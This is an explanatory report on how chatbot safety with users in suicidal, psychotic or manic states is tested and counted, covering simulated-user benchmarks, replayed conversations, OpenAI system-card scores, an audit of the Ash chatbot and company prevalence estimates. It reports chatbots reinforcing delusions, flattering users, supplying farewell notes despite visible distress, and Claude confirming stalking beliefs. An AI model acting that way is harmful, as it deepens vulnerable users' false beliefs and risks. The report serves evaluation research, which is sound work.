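The largest of these tests came in August 2026 from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 behaviours, as Axios reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* says the test covered 77 model versions, or about 650 conversations each. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their own users' chats and gave Transluce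 anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves.

Transluce found that recent models very rarely encouraged suicide explicitly and were much less likely than earlier ones to reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing, farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Helpful and harmful content increasingly appeared in the same reply, for example when a model urged the user to seek support and then supplied what the user had asked for. A test that only checks for crisis resources would pass such a reply. These mixed replies are still an improvement, because older models often produced the harmful content without expressing concern.

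According to some coverage of Transluce's work, older models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated conversations. Jordan News attributes this figure to previous studies, which may have used different personas and scoring rules, so it can't serve as a baseline for Transluce's results. "Up to" also means that 82% is the worst result, not a typical one.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. That October, it announced that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in its own test, a set of long conversations that it based on real situations and chose because they were likely to go wrong. This figure could refer to replies or to whole conversations. If 5% of replies fail, independently of one another, a conversation with 40 dangerous moments has an 87% chance of at least one failure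 (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), compared with 5% if the failure rate applies to whole conversations.

### Replaying a conversation

Before each reply, a language model processes as much of the earlier conversation as fits in its *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. It has no separate impression of the user that builds up over time. The original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, so the start of a long conversation soon dropped out. Some recent windows hold hundreds of thousands of words. Models also tend to continue patterns in the text they process, including those in their own earlier replies.

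Researchers can give a model a conversation it never had and ask it to continue. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used this method to vary the history while keeping the user's next message the same. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. Lee became convinced that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot adopted a name and claimed to be conscious. The team then sent five other models 12 test messages on subjects such as stopping medication or cutting off family. Each model received each message with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns.

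Raters who did not know which model had written each reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours and four protective ones. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 for risk with no history. GPT-5.2 Instant's protective score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns, and its risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Claude Opus 4.5's protective score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 with the full history.

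The two safer models used the conversation history as evidence that Lee was unwell. They quoted his earlier statements as warning signs and apologised for having gone along with his ideas. Without the history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated the same delusional messages as metaphor or philosophy. A single-turn test would have made GPT-5.2 look less safe than it was in a long conversation, and GPT-4o look safer than it was.

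The study used a single invented conversation, and the models answered each message only once. The conversation also included earlier replies that the safer models might never have written. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, might have objected in the tenth turn, and the conversation would never have reached this point. The test therefore shows whether a model can recover from a bad conversation, but not how often it would get into one.

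*DelusionEval* uses the same method with real conversations from the donated logs that Moore and colleagues analysed. It splits the conversations into stretches of up to 20 messages and asks each model to reply to every user message. Each new test continues from the original transcript, regardless of what the tested model replied before.

Every model produced less delusional content than the original chatbots had, but this isn't good evidence of progress because the researchers selected these stretches of conversation for their harmful replies. Even the same model would probably do better on a second try. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, had a delusional content rate of 50.3% in the test, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations. Some of the difference may also come from ChatGPT's hidden instructions and memory feature, which the test leaves out. The better baseline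 is therefore 50.3%, and GPT-5.4's 15.6% is still a large improvement.

A model can also score well on one measure and poorly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the least sycophantic, at 9.9%, but it discouraged harm only 5% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

### Comparing the results

| Test | User's messages | Length | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
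| psychosis-bench | Fixed script by a clinician | 12 turns | LLM judge |
| SIM-VAIL | Improvised by a model | Up to 10 turns | LLM judge |
| VERA-MH | Improvised by a model | Up to 30 turns | LLM judge |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Written by a researcher | Up to 116 turns of history, then one reply | People |
| DelusionEval | Real users' logs | Up to 20 messages, with up to 350 earlier ones in a separate analysis | LLM judge |

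GPT-4o did poorly on delusions in all four tests that covered them, and later OpenAI models did better. Claude models were the safest or among the safest in the first two tests and in Nicholls and colleagues' study. A reviewer of SIM-VAIL noticed that its judge, a Claude model, seemed to rate Claude's replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 did. This may have made Claude Sonnet 4.5's results look slightly better, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because psychosis-bench used an OpenAI model as its judge and Nicholls and colleagues used human raters.

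Across the tests, chatbots also responded better to open danger than to hidden danger. Psychosis-bench found this by comparing its paired scripts, and Transluce found it in creative requests. One of the worst results in psychosis-bench came from a conversation in which a user with messianic beliefs presents plans for a cult as plans for a retreat.

The evidence that newer models are safer is mixed. The pattern holds for most of the models in SIM-VAIL and for Transluce's comparison, but *DelusionEval* found no reliable link between a model's release date and its behaviour. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal relationship with the user in 27% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast were both new when Nicholls and colleagues found them risky. Safety seems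 to depend more on what each company trained its models to do than on when the models were released.

The studies conflict most clearly on the effect of conversation length. Nicholls and colleagues found that a long history made the best models safer, but in *DelusionEval* it made replies worse. With 350 more messages of history, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Delusional content rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 extra messages.

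Different starting points may explain this. Nicholls and colleagues began with no history, so their first 50 turns gave the models their first evidence that Lee was ill. Most test points in *DelusionEval* already have some history, so the extra messages may add little new evidence of danger but many more examples of the chatbot playing along. A model's replies might improve as the warning signs appear and then deteriorate as the conversation continues. Claude's decline between 50 and 116 turns fits this explanation, but 12 test messages are too few to establish it. The *DelusionEval* figures may also partly reflect which users have conversations long enough to supply 350 earlier messages.

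### How real the simulated users are

For the journal version of SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated a sample of exchanges and gave the simulated users' messages an average of 4.14 out of 5 for realism. The clinicians who rated VERA-MH gave its simulated users lower averages of 3.43 for how they presented as people with mental health problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study saw only one message and one reply at a time, whereas VERA-MH's raters read whole conversations, over which it is harder for a model to keep a simulated person convincing.

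Early versions of VERA-MH's simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then instructed them, among other things, to end the conversation if they no longer expected useful information. Many left in apparent frustration. That may be realistic for most people, but the people in the reported cases kept talking to the chatbot.

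Simulated users can also turn out milder than their designers intended. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians gave 59 ratings of suicide risk that differed from the level in the simulated user's instructions, and 53 of those were lower. In one conversation, the model refused to play the role. Developers train these models to avoid harmful content, which may make them poor at portraying someone in serious danger.

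SIM-VAIL has the opposite problem, because its simulated users push harder than most people would. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns that the results don't estimate how often concerning exchanges happen in ordinary use. Nour describes the results as a "risk floor", since 30 personas will miss many dangerous combinations of illness, culture and language. That description can apply only to the kinds of failure that exist, not to how often they happen.

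A stricter check would mix real and simulated conversations and ask clinicians to tell them apart. Transluce took a step in that direction by using patterns from real chats, but outsiders can't check how well those patterns represent the companies' users.

### Whether judges agree with clinicians

The same 27 doctors also rated the safety of the chatbots' replies. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the LLM judge's and 0.41 with one another's, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Nour reasonably concludes that the judge agreed with the doctors at least as much as they agreed with each other. But because the doctors agreed so little, matching them is a low standard, and either they or the judge could be wrong about any particular reply.

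Agreement was much higher for VERA-MH. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view. These figures aren't directly comparable with SIM-VAIL's because the two studies used different statistics. VERA-MH's design also made agreement easier. Its six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, trained together and answered specific questions about a single risk, while SIM-VAIL's doctors used a slider to rate the safety of isolated exchanges involving five conditions.

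In VERA-MH, a majority of clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour as having high potential for harm 106 times, and the four models that served as judges each missed between 16 and 24 of these. When clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

The other two automated tests have weaker support. Au Yeung and colleagues report no comparison between their judge and human raters. *DelusionEval* relies on the agreement that Moore and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Flash, but it used GPT-5.1 as its judge, which may apply the same cut-off scores more strictly or leniently.

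### Ten turns and five thousand messages

A 10-turn conversation has 20 messages, while the longest conversation in the donated logs had about 5,000. Most of the donated conversations were far shorter than that, so the tests are as long as many real conversations, but shorter than the ones that worry clinicians most.

SIM-VAIL extended its shorter conversations to the full 10 turns to check whether they had ended too early. The average concern score rose by only 0.23 points, so stopping at turn 6 or 8 made little difference, but the test doesn't show what would happen by turn 500. Users also return after a night's sleep and start new conversations with saved memories carried over, but VERA-MH treats every conversation as independent, and *DelusionEval* leaves out memory systems.

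Running the simulations for longer wouldn't necessarily solve this. Nicholls and colleagues question whether a model can play a person in crisis coherently over a long exchange. If it can't, the chatbot's later replies are to a user who makes no sense. Replaying real logs avoids that problem but raises privacy concerns. *DelusionEval* doesn't release its longer chat histories because its researchers couldn't reliably check them for names and other identifying details, as they could by hand for 20-message stretches. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the part of the test that comes closest to the reported cases.

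## Why good test scores and reported harm can both be true

Adam Raine was using GPT-4o when he died. Edelson PC, the law firm representing his parents, writes that the model scored 100% when OpenAI tested it with single prompts about self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in conversations with several rounds. The complaint cites the system card for GPT-5, the document in which OpenAI reports its safety tests, and alleges that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts.

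The scores are genuine and also appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which came out the same month and describes both tests. The older "standard" test consists of requests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The newer one, Production Benchmarks, uses conversations closer to real ChatGPT traffic, most with many turns. In both tests a language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that didn't break OpenAI's policy. The complaint calls this a success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions, but the model only has to avoid writing forbidden content, so a curt refusal would normally pass.

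| Model | Standard test, self-harm | Production Benchmarks, self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.9% |

Conversation length alone can't explain GPT-4o's drop of 26.5 points. OpenAI made the second test harder, with less straightforward requests, because its recent models were all scoring close to 100% on the first. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to send GPT-4o the same requests with and without a long conversation before them, as Nicholls and colleagues did with their invented user, Lee.

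Among the models compared, GPT-4o tied for first place on the standard test but came last on the harder one, 16 points behind the next model. The standard test had become too easy to show this gap.

OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks in July 2025, three months after Adam's death, so probably no one had the 73.5% figure during his conversations. The card doesn't list the tests OpenAI ran before it released GPT-4o, so we can't tell from it whether the company neglected long conversations.

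### A test that came after the model

A model can also do badly at something nobody has tested. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might even reinforce the idea.

OpenAI then built a test for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the default version of GPT-5 from 15 August scored 27.3%, while the updated version from 3 October scored 92.6%. On a second new test, for emotional reliance on the chatbot, the score rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Neither test existed when the August model launched. That model scored 87.4% and 80.5% on the two self-harm tests, and those scores would not have revealed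 its poor performance on the delusions, psychosis and mania test.

Part of the improvement comes from OpenAI building the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Almost any different model would probably have done better than the August one. GPT-5 Thinking, the slower version that reasons before replying, provides a rough check because the October update did not change it. It scored 46.6% on the same test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). That is better than the August model's 27.3% but far below the updated model's 92.6%, so most of the rise probably came from the new training.

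The 46.6% also means the headline score didn't apply to every model ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI had started to redirect sensitive conversations to safer models, which should help if the software recognises them.

OpenAI describes the score in two ways. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes it as the share of replies that comply with the company's "desired behaviors". The addendum describes it as the share that contain no disallowed content, which is a lower standard. A reply to the sleepless driver could contain nothing disallowed and still fail to suggest that he go to bed.

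### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to draw bad replies. They are typically very long and already contain undesirable replies from earlier models, and the company describes them as close to a "worst case". The August model's score of 27.3% therefore doesn't mean that it mishandled nearly three-quarters of real conversations with people who had delusions.

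A model can therefore score worse on a fixed test while behaving better in use. Before a full release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, giving the new model to some users and comparing its replies with those the old model gives to others. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 78.5% for emotional reliance on the fixed test, down from 81.2% for its predecessor, but it produced fewer undesirable replies in the A/B test, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. On delusions and mania, GPT-5.1 Instant's fixed-test score fell from 94.4% to 88.3%, while its live results improved slightly, though with low confidence.

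One possible explanation is that a new model handles common, mild cases better and rare, extreme ones worse. Live results would then mostly reflect the improvement, while the test would mostly reflect the decline. A family whose relative had one of the extreme conversations would be right to care more about the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published the following May, says the company was still planning to investigate differences between its tests and live results.

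### Training for the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people start aiming for it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) applies this to fixed sets of prompts. A model trained on those prompts may learn to answer them well without becoming safer in general.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it calls taxonomies, and used them both to train GPT-5 and to measure its performance, though it doesn't say that it trained the model on the test conversations. Suppose a guide covers how to respond when someone believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, but doesn't mention asking when the person last slept. The model would learn to respond carefully to the belief, and the grader would give it a good score even if it never asked about sleep.

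OpenAI's own figures for the October update vary considerably with the method of measurement. On the automated test, the failure rate fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a 90% reduction. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations counted 39% fewer undesirable replies.

The clinicians, who read the replies themselves, found the smallest improvement. They compared the October model with GPT-4o, while the other two figures compare it with the August version of GPT-5. That should have made the clinicians' figure larger, because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The conversations also differed, which could account for some of the gap.

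Newer tests can also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach 100%. By May 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users who react to the chatbot's replies. On the mental health version of this test, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both scored 100% and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 99.9%. These scores can't show which of the three is safest, and GPT-4o's perfect score had the same limitation. Scores on the self-harm version still differ. GPT-5.2 Instant, the oldest of the three, scored highest at 97.6%, followed by GPT-5.3 Instant at 92.4% and GPT-5.5 Instant at 91.3%.

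### The model and the product

Researchers usually test the model rather than the app people use. OpenAI runs its tests without ChatGPT's safeguards, which include software that blocks some harmful replies, so the product may be safer than its test scores indicate. But the safeguards can also fail. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its blocking software had sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were.

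Even a short set of instructions can change the results substantially. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17, using the companies' developer interfaces, and checked the replies against 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the checks. The failure rate fell to 24.9% when the researchers added a system prompt (instructions that the user doesn't see) that took account of the user's age.

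A critic could cite the study's first number and a company its second, both accurately. Neither number measures how often a particular app would fail a 15-year-old, because the app has its own instructions and may not know the user's age.

### Experts who disagree

A score also depends on someone's view of what a good reply looks like. When clinicians judged whether replies from OpenAI's models were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54 if clinicians approved of half the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they approved of 80%, because chance agreement would be higher.

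Suppose a user writes that they sometimes wish they wouldn't wake up. One chatbot immediately asks about suicide plans and gives a helpline number. Another asks what has been happening and brings up the helpline two messages later. One psychiatrist might consider the second approach dangerously slow, while another might worry that the first would make the user stop talking.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found disagreements among three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same instructions, but their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where they had different tolerances for risk and different views on how directive a chatbot should be. The study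 concludes that better measurement won't remove such differences, because they reflect what each psychiatrist values.

The clinicians who tested VERA-MH agreed much more, at 0.77, but they were answering specific questions about a single risk. According to Belli and colleagues, asking narrower questions in a fixed order helped LLM judges agree with clinicians at least as closely as the clinicians agreed with each other. Two clinicians can easily agree on whether a chatbot gave a crisis number, even if they disagree about whether it did so at the right moment. Narrow questions make a test more repeatable partly by leaving out what experts disagree on. OpenAI's 92.6% therefore measures how well the replies followed the company's policy, as judged by a language model. A panel of psychiatrists might score the same replies higher or lower.

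### Scoring the course of a conversation

Two 40-turn conversations could end with the same chatbot message urging a deluded user to call a doctor, even if the chatbot questioned the delusion from the third turn in one and agreed with it for 39 turns in the other. A test that scores only the final reply would give both full marks.

Morrin argues that tests should assess how a conversation develops. Many tests score only the final reply, and newer ones often stop after five turns because short conversations are cheaper to run and easier to label. But behaviours such as empathy and talk of a relationship usually first appear after the second turn and then build on one another. The paper compares judging a chatbot by its unsafe replies to running an alcohol programme only for people who already have jaundice.

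Tests could instead record when the first warning sign appears, how the user's certainty changes, and whether the chatbot corrects itself after going along with a false belief. Researchers could also use survival analysis to measure how many turns pass before a conversation becomes dangerous. Medical schools already assess trainee doctors on whole interviews with actors, which typically last dozens of turns.

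Some companies have started to test their models in long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published a graph of how its models responded to requests for self-harm instructions in conversations of up to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 did worse as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version stayed more stable. Anthropic also tests long conversations, but in December 2025 it published only overall scores.

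*TherapyProbe* (2026) shows that simple tests can miss failures. It used simulated users with six personas to search for failures in three chatbots. All three had passed tests with direct statements of suicidal intent, but they failed when the user revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. The most common problem, accounting for 19 of the 67 failures, was a "validation spiral", in which the chatbot kept reflecting the user's feelings back without offering another way to see them. The search deliberately steered conversations towards failures, so these counts can't show how often real users would encounter them.

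Morrin also questions whether ending a conversation is as safe as test designers assume. People who stop psychotherapy early tend to do worse, and people who contact crisis lines often improve during the conversation. A chatbot that abruptly refuses to discuss suicide might therefore leave a user worse off even if it passes a test for forbidden content. The comparison with therapy and crisis lines is only suggestive, since nobody has shown that a chatbot's refusal has the same effect.

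Even a perfect record of the conversation leaves out the person's state of mind. A new father making a joke and a person becoming manic might both write that they have hardly slept and have never felt so clear-headed, and a grader would see the same words. Morrin points out that some of psychiatry's highest-risk patients say the least, while others whose speech is hard to follow pose no danger to anyone.

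The paper therefore recommends studying people as well as text. After a short conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how much they want to continue. They could also check how participants slept that night. Nobody yet knows which of these measures, or which features of a transcript, best predict serious harm. Until then, a more detailed score that covers the conversation's trajectory could be just as misleading as a score for the last reply.

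### What 600 safe replies can hide

Serious failures may be too rare for a test to catch. In the study by Stamatis and colleagues, GPT-5 gave no direct answers in 600 attempts at McBain's very high-risk questions. To see what this rules out, suppose that the model has a probability *p* of failing each time, independently of the other attempts. The chance of no failures in 600 attempts is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. Statisticians often treat a value of *p* as implausible if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest plausible value then comes from

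(1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 600 = 0.5%.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This shortcut, the *rule of three*, works whenever a large number of attempts produces no failures.

OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. If each of them asked for dangerous information once, a failure rate of up to 0.5% means that up to 6,000 people a week could receive a dangerous answer from a model that passed every test. The real number could also be zero, and the test can't show which is right. Many of these people never ask for dangerous information. Lowering the upper limit to 60 people a week would take 60,000 independent attempts without a failure.

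The 600 attempts are also weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because they are six questions asked 100 times each. Repeating one question reveals little about how a model would answer a different one. GPT-5.1 gave nearly all of its direct answers to a single question, and if McBain's team had left that question out, the model would have looked almost perfect.

A more cautious calculation counts each question once. If a model handles all six safely, it could still plausibly mishandle up to about 39% of similar questions (solving (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.05, where *p* is the share mishandled). This assumes the six questions are a random sample of what people at risk ask, but researchers wrote them for a study. Six hundred different questions from real conversations, each asked once, would be a much stronger test.

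### When tests overstate the danger

Tests can also make chatbots look worse than they are. OpenAI's tests leave out some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and automated graders can mark good replies as bad. When Bentley and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of individual clinicians, the most common disagreement was over replies that the clinicians rated as best practice and GPT-4o rated as potentially very harmful.

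Stamatis and colleagues made the most direct comparison between tests and real use. They audited 20,000 randomly selected sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot, half from September 2025 and half from December. An LLM judge read each session four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's safety software had already caught 456 of these. Two clinical psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of those 80 sessions.

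The three exceptions all involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the only sign was an ambiguous abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but didn't give a helpline number. In the third, Ash helped calm the user's urge to self-harm, and the user later left grateful feedback.

Three failures in 20,000 sessions is a rate of 0.015%. In the same study's harmful-content test, 6.2% of Ash's replies to prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs were harmful, about 400 times that rate. But most of the 20,000 sessions contained no sign of suicide or self-harm, so this kind of failure could not occur in them. Among the 80 sessions with a confirmed risk that the safety software had missed, the failure rate was 3.8%. If the 456 sessions that the software flagged all involved a real risk and Ash handled them properly, the rate across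 both groups would be about 0.6%.

The two results also cover different failures, because the audit counted missing crisis resources and the test counted harmful information. Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of the test's suicide and self-harm prompts, so most of its 6.2% harmful-reply rate came from prompts about eating disorders and drugs, which the audit didn't cover. The audit is good evidence that failures are much rarer per ordinary conversation than per test prompt, but weak evidence that Ash handles a dangerous moment better than its test results suggest.

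There are other reasons for caution. Most of the authors work for Ash's maker. The users whose sessions were studied had consented to this use of their data, and they may differ from users who hadn't. The live product had safety software that the tests left out, so the audit and the tests assessed different systems. The psychologists saw only sessions that the LLM judge had flagged. A September session needed one flag in four readings, but a December session needed three, which may partly explain why the psychologists found no failures in the December sessions.

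The researchers later checked the judge by having clinicians review 600 randomly selected conversations without seeing the judge's labels. Six contained a genuine risk. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in every one. This is reassuring, but with only six cases, the true failure rate in risky conversations could still be as high as 39%.

The audit also didn't follow users or record their health after their sessions. It counted a session as a success if Ash provided a crisis number, whether or not the user called it.

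## Counts from real conversation traffic

Ash's makers could audit 20,000 sessions because they held the transcripts. OpenAI and Anthropic hold far more, so they can estimate how many of their users show signs of distress. OpenAI published such estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of conversations in which Claude might have distorted users' beliefs or decisions.

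### How a company makes the count

Counting these conversations starts with a taxonomy, a written guide to what should be included. OpenAI's guide for psychosis and mania covers severe symptoms and weaker signals, such as an isolated delusion. Its guide for emotional reliance is meant to separate healthy use from an attachment that crowds out a person's relationships or obligations.

Engineers then build a *classifier*, a program that flags messages or conversations that appear to fit the definition. A company can run the classifier on a random sample of traffic and calculate the share it flags. People should then read samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations to see how often the classifier is wrong.

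OpenAI published three estimates. The numbers of people below are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the figure used in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
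| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total of three million. At ChatGPT's more recent figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, the same percentages would give 840,000 people in the first row and 1.8 million in each of the others, but the percentages may have changed.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by counting how many accounts flagged in one week were flagged again in later weeks.

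### When most flags are wrong

These conditions are so rare in the traffic that a classifier's false positives can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 100 of a million users are in a psychotic or manic episode. A classifier that catches 90% of real cases will find 90 of them. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 users, that adds about 1,000 people. Of the roughly 1,090 flagged users, 90, or about 8%, are real cases.

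*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the classifier catches. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall. It gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate as above, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Anyone who took the 1,090 flags at face value would think that 0.109% of users were ill, about 11 times the true rate. A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for this:

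true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (recall − false-flag rate)

= (0.109% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.01%.

But a small error in the false-flag rate can change the corrected count a lot. If the rate were 0.09%, the 1,090 flags would imply about 210 real cases. If it were 0.11%, false flags alone would account for all 1,090 flags.

A safer method is to have clinicians read a few hundred flagged conversations and calculate what share are real cases. This gives a good estimate of the cases the classifier caught, but not of those it missed. In the example, the ten missed cases are among nearly 999,000 unflagged users, so reviewers would have to check about 100,000 people to find one.

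In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't give its classifier's precision or recall, or say whether it corrected its percentages for false flags. Uncorrected false flags could make the 0.07% figure too high, but it could also be too low, because a classifier can't detect an illness that doesn't show in what a person writes.

Counting users instead of messages can raise the share of false alarms. Suppose a million users each send 25 messages in a week, and one flagged message is enough to count a user. At OpenAI's rates for psychosis and mania, 2,500 messages and 700 users would be flagged. If 10% of the flagged messages were mistakes, those 250 messages could come from 250 different people, while a person in a real episode may send many alarming messages. More than a third of the 700 flagged users would then be false alarms, compared with 10% of the flagged messages.

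Even so, the estimates are useful for judging scale. If nine out of ten users flagged for suicidal planning were flagged wrongly, 120,000 real cases a week would remain.

### Changes in ChatGPT's replies

OpenAI also used live traffic to estimate the effect of its October 2025 update. It reported that, compared with the August version of GPT-5, the updated model gave 65% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines in difficult mental health conversations, 65% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% fewer in those involving emotional reliance. The suicide and self-harm figure also reflects additional safeguards, so the new model may not account for all of that reduction.

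False flags should affect these comparisons less than they affect the prevalence estimates, since the classifier probably makes similar mistakes before and after an update. But OpenAI gives only the relative change, and a 65% reduction could mean that the share of poor replies fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning received one relevant reply a week, 84,000 replies a week would still be poor in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

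The prevalence figures count what users write, so they also wouldn't necessarily fall if ChatGPT's replies improved. A chatbot with perfect replies could still have 0.15% of its users expressing suicidal intent each week.

### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Anthropic's study, *Who's in Charge?*, looks at the chatbot's side of the conversation as well as the user's. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment", in which a chatbot distorts the user's picture of reality, replaces the user's moral judgements with its own, or leads the user to act against their own values.

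A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four factors that might increase the risk, including the user's vulnerability and attachment to the chatbot. Anthropic gives approximate rates in its summary of the study.

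| Rating | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Anthropic's severe rate for beliefs, 0.076%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone. If a user with common symptoms feared a rare disease and Claude confirmed it without caveats, the conversation would count as severe even if the user showed no signs of psychosis or mania.

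Some of the conversations resemble the reported cases of delusion. The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations and has a language model summarise each group, so they didn't read users' chats themselves. In one group, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that users were victims of organised stalking, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations typically lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Across the moderate and severe cases of reality distortion, Claude agreed with users' existing beliefs far more often than it invented false information, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

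Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). These were roughly 10% and 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. They think these rates are probably minimums, because many users would never return to the same conversation to report what happened.

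The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but this is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would do so for every conversation that a human hadn't rated severe. The first filter also removed just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

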